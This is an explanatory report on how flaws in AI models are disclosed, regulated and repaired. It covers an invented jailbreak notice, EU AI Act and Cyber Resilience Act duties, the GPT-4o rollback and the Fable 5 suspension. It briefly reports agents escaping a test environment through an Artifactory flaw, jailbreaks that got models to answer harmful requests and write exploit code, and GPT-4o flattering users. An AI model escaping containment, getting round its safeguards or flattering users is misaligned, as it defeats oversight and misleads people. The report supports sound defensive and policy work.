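Hugging Face was right to publish within days and state the open questions rather than wait for a complete account. But its statement about tampering covered only public models, so owners of private models had no assurance that theirs were unaltered. It also gave no exact dates for the intrusion, which owners would have needed to identify suspicious activity or recent downloads, and did not say when it would post its next update. In the comments, a reader asked whether there was a feed for future security notices.

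A detailed report followed in late July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change, container image or package distributed through its software supply chain. It also saw no bulk extraction from its databases in the logs it reviewed. Dubach cautions that such findings have limits. For example, finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder could not have published one. An owner who keeps signed copies or file fingerprints elsewhere can check a model without relying on the platform's investigation.

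In the same incident, the agents escaped their test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. That flaw was handled in the usual way for software, and Willison (2026) links to the notes for a new release, which list eight CVE numbers. Under OpenAI's policy, the behaviour of the models that exploited the flaw would not qualify for a CVE number.

### A model notice

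The notice below is for the invented incident. The developer has already warned the hosting platform and the downstream providers it knows. The notice's severity ratings depend on how the model is used, because a jailbreak in a public chatbot matters more than one in a tool that only a few trained staff can use.

| Part of the notice | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Number and date | Notice 1, 1 June, 09:00 UTC |
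| Affected versions | Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the base model, including quantised copies. File fingerprints are attached. |
| Derivatives | Treat every derivative as affected until you have tested it. In a random sample of 60 from 3,000 declared derivatives, 45 failed. |
| Not yet known | Whether version 2.0 is affected |
| The flaw | A certain form of prompt makes the model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. We are withholding the wording. |
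| Test | 100 requests, each with and without the jailbreak, 30 attempts each. Your copy fails if it complies with 10 or more of the jailbreak versions. Owners can request the prompts from the security address below. |
| Severity | High for products open to the public or able to use other tools; medium for internal products without such tools |
| Interim controls | Filter the model's answers, disconnect tools it does not need, and keep logs of refused and filtered requests. |
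| Repair | None yet. Updating the program that runs the model will not help. |
| Pass this on | If you supply a product built on this model, tell your customers the product's name and your test result. |
| Next update | 8 June, 09:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new to report |
| Contact | A monitored security address |

The fingerprints identify unmodified copies of the developer's files, and the instruction on derivatives covers modified copies, whose fingerprints differ. If later tests raise the severity rating, as happened with Log4j 2.15.0, the developer should put the change at the top of the next notice, since people who postponed action because of the first rating may not read further down.

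## Legal duties to notify deployers, users and authorities

The developer in the invented incident published its notice voluntarily, and few laws would have forced it to. Most notification laws require whoever sells the finished product to report to a public authority after an attack or an injury. Only some also require the seller to tell customers, and these laws often don't cover the developer of a base model at all.

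The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties fall on a *provider*, a firm that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission publishes the amended text.

### What the AI Act requires of a model's developer

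The Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which include most base language models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a *systemic risk*, though that threshold is under review.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a warning. The developer must write documentation for firms that intend to build the model into AI systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

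A downstream provider could argue that a newly found jailbreak is a limitation that the documentation must cover, since leaving out the jailbreak in the invented incident would hardly give a good understanding of the model. But "make available" describes a document that a firm can consult, and Article 53 sets no deadline for updating it. The wording could also exclude a firm whose product is already on sale, because it refers to firms that "intend" to integrate the model, though there would then be little point in requiring documentation to be kept up to date.

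Annex XII sets the minimum information that developers must give downstream providers. It includes the model's intended tasks, size, licence, input formats and the origin of its training data, but not its known weaknesses or test results. Developers must, however, include evaluation results in the documentation they prepare for the authorities.

On the better reading of Article 53, a developer who learns of a serious flaw has to correct its documentation but does not have to tell anyone it has done so. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) distinguishes "push" arrangements, in which the supplier sends information unprompted, from "pull" arrangements, in which the customer asks for it. Article 53 relies mainly on pull, but push suits facts the customer does not know exist, such as a new flaw in its base model.

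Developers can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to answer a downstream provider's request for further information, normally within 14 days. This helps firms that have heard about a jailbreak and want the details, but others have no reason to ask.

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts many developers of open-weight models from documentation duties. A model qualifies if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the developer has published the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and a licence that restricts who may use the model, or for what, may not qualify. The developers of many exempt models know the least about who uses them.

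Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. Under Recital 115, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, a developer whose model causes a serious incident should report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the Commission and national authorities "without undue delay". Signatories to the Code's safety chapter accept fixed deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

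A *serious incident* involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Finding a jailbreak or planting a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered is therefore not a serious incident. Even when an incident occurs, the report goes to the authorities, and Recital 115 does not mention downstream providers.

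### Firms that modify a model

Most publishers of derivatives have no duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a firm that modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model does not automatically take on the obligations of a model provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rough test, that a firm takes them on if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Quantising a model or fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples takes far less.

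Cursor probably passed that threshold with Composer 2. If only a quarter of the total computing went into the Kimi base, Cursor's further training used about three times as much computing as the base did. Cursor would then have to provide its own documentation of the changes it made, to the extent that it supplies the model in the EU.

The Granite 3.1 family is the more usual case. Two derivatives link IBM's model to 128 others. If the publishers of those two did only ordinary fine-tuning, the Act does not oblige them to pass on a warning from IBM.

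### Complaints, orders and recall of a model

A downstream provider can complain to the European Commission about a model developer. Under Article 89, the complaint must give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the firm thinks the developer broke them. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began. The firm emails a form in any official EU language and explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones.

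The complaint channel covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A firm that learned of a jailbreak from the news could therefore complain only that the developer's documentation was out of date, and not even that if the open-source exemption applied. A deployer such as the insurer in the earlier example cannot use the channel, because it has not built an AI system on the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask a developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk makes promises in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever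 is higher.

In urgent cases, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission must first find evidence that the developer has probably broken the Act. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so leaving a dangerous flaw unfixed could be a breach. A smaller developer has no such duty and may have a badly flawed model without breaking any rule. If a complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

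Recall is the power closest to a compulsory warning. The Act defines the recall of an AI system by its aim, so a measure can count as a recall even if it only partly succeeds. If the Commission applied the same idea to open weights, it could ask the developer to write to every known holder and post a notice for the rest. The order would bind only the developer, so holders could keep running their copies.

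### High-risk systems

The Act's clearest duty to tell customers applies to providers of *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring or pricing life and health insurance, and AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

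A jailbreak can trigger this duty because high-risk systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Suppose a firm sells health insurers a pricing tool built on the flawed base model in the invented incident. It receives the developer's notice, runs the test and finds that its copy fails. The firm now has good reason to think that the tool breaks the Act, so it must tell the insurers. The developer's voluntary notice has created a legal duty for the firm. Unfortunately, a firm may therefore prefer not to subscribe to warnings.

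A high-risk provider often depends on information from further up the chain. Article 25 has two rules on this.

Paragraph 2 applies when someone changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer in the earlier example began using its claims assistant to price health policies, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm that sold the assistant would have to cooperate, which since the July amendments explicitly includes disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". This duty falls on the supplier of the system, not on the developer of the model inside it. The supplier can avoid the duty by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

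Paragraph 4 does apply to the model's developer. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model or other component for it must agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires a firm that downloads the open weights of such a model for a high-risk product to have a written agreement with the publisher, who may be a hobbyist the firm has never contacted.

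Schnurr would limit paragraph 4 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would get what it needs from its own suppliers. He argues that one firm could not find every upstream supplier, let alone sign an agreement with each. His reading is workable, but warnings would pass along one contract at a time, as fixes for Log4j did, and a supplier of open weights with no contract would have no duty under it. He concedes that paragraph 4 largely leaves out duties between suppliers further up the chain. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, published his paper in a series that several members supported. He presents his view as independent of theirs.

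The parties to a contract can add the warning duty that the Act lacks. Schnurr suggests that suppliers might share information such as newly identified risks, security weaknesses, patches, recall decisions and incidents in other systems that use the same component. The contract should also name a contact and set a time limit. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 to the offences that can bring a fine.

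### Reports after a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. They must report as soon as they establish a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. If the same company made both the model and the system, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead.

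The provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. Overwriting the flawed weights in response to a jailbreak could destroy the evidence, so the provider should keep an exact copy of the old version and its settings.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's reporting duties. The model's developer has no equivalent duty. Schnurr notes that Article 73 does not require suppliers to cooperate in an investigation, so any such duty must come from the written agreement under Article 25.

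Most of these rules do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed Articles 20, 25 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But the amendments also postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, so Article 73 seems to bind no one before December 2027.

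Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing a flawed base model with a different one might count as a significant change, so repairing an old product could bring it under the full set of high-risk rules. A firm therefore has reason to take legal advice before replacing the model, but the prospect of extra duties is a poor reason to keep the flaw.

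Schnurr notes that the EU's general market surveillance regulation already requires providers of AI systems at every level of risk to inform authorities if they have reason to believe that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software. It requires manufacturers to report when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, even if nobody has yet come to harm. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the timetable, which began on 11 September 2026:

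- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due within a month. The manufacturer submits each report once, through a single platform, to the national response team in the country of its main establishment. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally sees it at the same time. In exceptional cases, the first team can delay sharing the report for security reasons, which could matter for a jailbreak that has no fix.

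The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take. If it is slow, the response team may tell them. For ordinary software products, the manufacturer's duty is the strongest EU requirement now in force to warn customers about a security flaw. It also covers products sold before December 2027, when the Act's other rules begin.

Before applying the law to a model, someone has to decide whether the model is part of a product. The law covers software that a manufacturer puts on the market, including components sold separately, and it defines software as "computer code". Weights are numbers that a program reads, so it is doubtful whether a file of weights published alone is software. If a firm sells the weights packaged with a program, the whole package is a product, and any weakness in the weights counts as a weakness in the product.

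A hosted model is usually a service, and the law covers a service only if a product's manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, as a part the product needs to work. If a firm sells an app that calls another company's general-purpose model, the app is a product but the model probably is not. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is also outside the main duties. In all these cases the law applies to the firm that sells the product, and often not to the model's developer.

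The next step is to decide whether a jailbreak is an *actively exploited vulnerability*. The law requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness in a system without its owner's permission. Different uses of the same jailbreak give different answers:

| What happened | Does the manufacturer have to report it? |
| --- | --- |
| A researcher tests the jailbreak on their own copy | No. The owner agreed and nobody acted maliciously. |
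| Someone jailbreaks a copy that they downloaded, to get harmful instructions | Probably not. The malicious person owns the system. |
| A stranger makes an insurer's claims assistant approve false claims | Probably yes. The stranger attacked someone else's system. |
| A stranger gets harmful instructions from the same assistant | Uncertain. The insurer's data and systems are unharmed, but the law's idea of a cyber threat includes harm to other people. |

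A firm that is unsure whether it must report a flaw would be wise to do so, since an unnecessary report takes a few hours and a missed one can lead to a fine. A flaw may need reporting even if it has no CVE number.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maker or maintainer. If a model counts as a component, a software firm that discovered a jailbreak would have to tell the model's developer, but the developer would have no matching duty to tell its other customers.

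### Liability for missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases the financial risk of staying silent about a flaw, though it does not require anyone to send a notice. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

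A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was necessary for safety and within its control. For example, if a firm sold a home medical adviser built on open weights, learned of a jailbreak and did nothing, it could not defend itself by arguing that nobody knew of the jailbreak on the day of sale.

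The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds such a model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects and may therefore have no one to share the cost with. Downstream providers thus have good reason to watch for flaws in the models they download, whether or not anyone has to warn them.

### The United States, China and South Korea

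Two US state laws on advanced AI require developers to report serious incidents to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term includes catastrophic harm, theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to warn the firms that build on their models, or to report an ordinary jailbreak.

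General consumer law may fill some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission relied on such law when it threatened to pursue companies that left customer data exposed to Log4Shell, and that approach is not limited to conventional software.

American car safety rules are an example of a stronger duty. A manufacturer must report a safety defect to the federal regulator within five working days of deciding that it exists, and notify owners within 60 days of that report. If a faulty part went into cars from several companies, the part's maker must report it, and each car company must report for its own vehicles. An equivalent rule for AI models would require the developer to report the flawed base model and every downstream provider to report its own product. Notification would be harder for models, though, because car companies can find owners through vehicle registration and nobody registers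 copies of a model.

A medical device manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health has ten working days to tell the Food and Drug Administration. Under the agency's recall guidelines, recipients of a recall notice should also pass it on to their own customers where necessary. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models lack this step.

China's rules on flaws in network products, which came up in the Log4j case, come closest to a duty to warn downstream firms. A supplier must report the flaw to the industry ministry and, if affected users need to act, promptly tell them how to repair it. The rules explicitly count downstream manufacturers as users. If the flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must notify that company immediately. The rules date from 2021 and concern security flaws in software and hardware, so it is unclear whether they cover a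 jailbreak in a model's weights.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage safety risks and report on this to the science ministry. The main duty it creates towards users is to tell them they are dealing with AI.

### The deadlines together

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Whom they must tell | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
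| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | A firm intends to build on a general-purpose model | Model developer, unless exempt as open source | Downstream providers, through documentation | None set | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25(2) | Someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one | Original system provider | New provider | None set | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
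| AI Act, Article 25(4) | A supplier's model or component is in a high-risk system | Supplier and high-risk provider | Each other, as they agree in writing | Set by the agreement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | High-risk provider | Distributors, deployers and importers; authorities if there is a risk | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
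| AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | High-risk provider | National authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |
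| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | Response team and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe security incident | Manufacturer | Response team and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerability in a component | Manufacturer | Maker or maintainer of the component | None set | 11 December 2027 |
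| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | Large frontier developer | State | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US vehicle recall rules | Safety defect | Manufacturer of the car or part | Federal regulator; owners | 5 working days; owners within 60 days of the report | In force |
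| US medical device rules | Correction or removal to reduce a health risk | Manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration | 10 working days | In force |
| China's network product rules | Security flaw in a product | Supplier | Industry ministry; affected users | 2 days; users promptly | 1 September 2021 |

### One flaw in two different years

The date of a flaw can matter as much as its severity. The next table applies EU law to the invented incident twice, with the developer giving notice on 1 June 2027 in one case and 1 June 2028 in the other. The developer released the model's weights under a free and open-source licence, outside any commercial activity, and the model poses no systemic risk. A software firm built two products on it without signing a contract with the developer. One is a claims assistant that an insurer installs on its own servers, and the other is a tool that a health insurer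 uses to set premiums. In the 2028 case, the firm has significantly redesigned the pricing tool since December 2027, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

| Time (UTC) | Invented event | Software firm's duty in 2027 | Software firm's duty in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June, 09:00 | The developer publishes its notice. The firm tests both products that day, and both fail. | No notice due | Correct, withdraw or disable the pricing tool immediately and tell the health insurer |
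| 3 June, 14:00 | The firm's logs show that a stranger used the jailbreak to make the claims assistant approve false claims. | Early warning by 14:00 on 4 June; full notification by 14:00 on 6 June; tell the insurer | The same |
| 5 June | The health insurer tells the firm that jailbroken answers led it to charge disabled applicants unlawful premiums. | No report under Article 73 | Report to the national authority by 20 June at the latest |
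| 10 June | The firm releases a filter that blocks the jailbreak. | Final report on the claims assistant by 24 June | The same |

In 2027 the firm could stay silent for two days about a claims assistant that it knew had failed the test, because no attacker had yet used the jailbreak against it. In 2028, but not in 2027, it must tell the health insurer about the pricing tool. The developer has no deadline in either year, so it could have kept the jailbreak secret until 10 June without missing any date in the table.

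## Repairing or withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it without first finding out who uses it. The developer has six main options and will often use several in turn, starting with the quickest. The speeds below are rough and don't include the time needed to confirm the flaw.

| Option | Speed | Whom it reaches | What it can break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
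| Add or tighten a filter | Hours to adjust one, days or weeks to train a new one | Every request that passes through the filter | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Change the model's standing instructions | Hours | Mainly users of the developer's own apps, because other firms usually write their own instructions | Tone and format of answers |
| Retrain | Weeks or more | Customers who move to the new version | Answers on unrelated subjects, and programs written for the old version |
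| Roll back to the previous version | About a day | Everyone on the current version | Anything that relied on the update's improvements |
| Send some requests to an older model | Almost immediate, if prepared | Only those requests | Quality, cost and tasks already under way |
| Switch the model off | Hours | Everyone | Every product without a fallback |

### Filters, rerouting and new versions

Anthropic combined filters with rerouting when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The filters are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harm. When one blocks a query, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some blocked requests would be harmless.

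Firms that call Fable 5 from their own programs have to opt in to this rerouting. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a refused request returns a technically successful response with a field that records the refusal. A product that checks only for errors could mistake the refusal for a finished answer and file an empty letter.

Filters can also come with conditions that some customers won't accept. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft removed the model from an internal tool because the practice conflicted with Microsoft's own rule against retention.

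Retraining is slower because the developer has to test the whole model again, and customers may then have to change their programs. Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary new release in June, rejects some settings that earlier models accepted. It also counts the same text as about 30% more tokens, the units in which Anthropic bills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

Going back to an older model can interrupt work too. Fable 5.1, which followed in September, returns a record of its reasoning that a product sends back at the next step. Earlier models can't read that record, so a product that switches to one of them partway through a long task loses it.

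### The GPT-4o rollback

According to its own account, published in May 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend it became clear that the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

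OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later suspected that several training changes had combined to cause the flattery, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rolling back the update removed the flaw before anyone fully understood it, but also removed whatever the update had improved.

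A rollback removes a flaw only if the operator has kept a version from before the flaw appeared. In the invented incident, the jailbreak works on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the base model, so returning from 1.1 to 1.0 would not stop it.

### Pinned versions and other firms' clouds

A *pinned version* is a fixed model that a customer requests by its exact name. For example, "claude-opus-4-20250514" referred to one dated version of Claude Opus 4. Pinning protects customers from unexpected changes to a model they have tested. But a repair released under a new name doesn't reach products that still request the old one, so those products keep the flaw.

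Suppose the developer in the invented incident also sells hosted access. Of its 1,000 customers, 700 use a name that always points to the newest version and 300 have pinned version 1.1. When the developer releases a repaired version, the 700 get it with their next request, but the 300 remain exposed to the jailbreak. The developer should therefore put a filter in front of version 1.1 at once, tell the 300 why they need to move and set a date for shutting it down.

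The usual notice for retiring a model is too long when the model is flawed. On 5 June 2026, Anthropic gave customers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. But Anthropic says that in its own apps, the default on Enterprise plans changes from an older Fable model to Fable 5.2 seven days after launch unless an administrator opts out. A week is little time to test a product thoroughly, but it limits how long an inattentive customer stays on an old version.

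A provider can change the filter in front of a hosted model even when a customer has pinned the model. Fable 5 returned in July under the same name with a stricter classifier, so a firm could have had a request answered on 10 June and the same request refused on 2 July.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS runs, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs (AWS, 2026). Anthropic can change the model directly on Claude Platform but has to ask AWS to act on Bedrock. Both companies had to act three days after launch.

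### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had given it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair security holes.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about both models from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick told the company to obtain an export licence before giving any "foreign person" access, wherever they were. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls.

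Lutnick gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, which consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

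Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. IsDown, an outage-monitoring service, logged the suspension notice at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. AWS then told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) dates the AWS notice to 01:26 on 13 June, 36 minutes after the suspension notice if that time is also UTC.

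Some customers then got misleading errors. APIYI, a reseller that reached Fable 5 through Bedrock, posted a notice at 02:25 UTC. According to APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), calls to the model were returning a message about an unexpected internal error, with advice to try again. A program that followed this advice could have kept retrying for weeks.

LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a better response. The service, which passes requests to many models, suspended Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. It returned an error saying the model had been deactivated and skipped the model in automatic routing.

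On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) adds that he exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day.

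The cloud services were less consistent. On 1 July the Japanese Claude reseller Classmethod tried several routes through Bedrock and reported the results in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A call routed through US data centres worked, but the worldwide route returned the same advice to try again, and another AWS interface did not recognise the model's name. Classmethod could not establish why the worldwide route failed, but a customer's product that relied on it would have had no service.

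### The new filter and the agreement with the government

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says it trained in close cooperation with the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts.

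The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users complained within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. This is the clearest 2026 example of a server-side fix disrupting customers' work, although nobody has published a count of the products affected. Anthropic promised to reduce false alarms.

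Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions:

- How much can an attacker do with the jailbreak that existing tools can't already do?
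- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question. It might score higher on effort, since it seems to have required little more than a plain request. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

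### What the shutdown achieved

As a technical recall, the shutdown was fast and nearly complete. Within hours of the order, Anthropic had suspended a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no customer had to install or delete anything. By contrast, images containing the xz backdoor stayed on Docker Hub long after the backdoor was fixed. The European Commission could expect a similarly fast and nearly complete shutdown if it used its recall power against a hosted model.

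The order restricted foreign users, but the recall also cut off American customers because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. The later exemption for named organisations was possible because Anthropic knew who they were. A developer that verifies its customers' identities in advance can cut off some of them and keep serving the rest.

Switching the model off stopped new answers but did not remove the answers already given in its first three days. If someone had trained another model on those answers, that model would have kept what it learned from them. The flaw also remained until Anthropic trained the new classifier.

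### Whether the order was justified

An effective recall can still be a mistake. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

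David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in June that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the safety issue so that Fable could return as soon as possible. He presented the order as temporary.

Anthropic complied but objected that "a narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a commercial product. It said no tester had found a *universal jailbreak* for Fable 5, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so applying the same standard to all of them would halt nearly all new releases.

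The company later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. All eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's less capable models. If those results are right, attackers could still get most of the same capabilities elsewhere after the shutdown.

There is a reasonable case for more caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so the safeguards on Fable 5 have a lot to block. One successful bypass might point to others. InfoQ reports that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in early testing.

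Even so, a licence requirement for foreigners does not fit this danger well, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Kessler acknowledged that the order had not gone through a review by several government departments, and said none was required. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether access to a hosted model counts as an export.

On the public evidence, the reported jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw the model. But that evidence is one-sided, because the tests are Anthropic's and the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler cited. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the Center published its findings, outsiders could check Anthropic's account and see whether the government had evidence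 of a more serious problem than the one Amazon reported.

### What a deployer should have ready

Customers of a hosted model need a fallback model that they have already tested, whatever the reason for a shutdown. They should run their product's own tasks on it, check that it accepts the same settings and confirm that its data-retention terms are acceptable. They should also test it for the flaw that prompted the switch, since many jailbreaks work on unrelated models.

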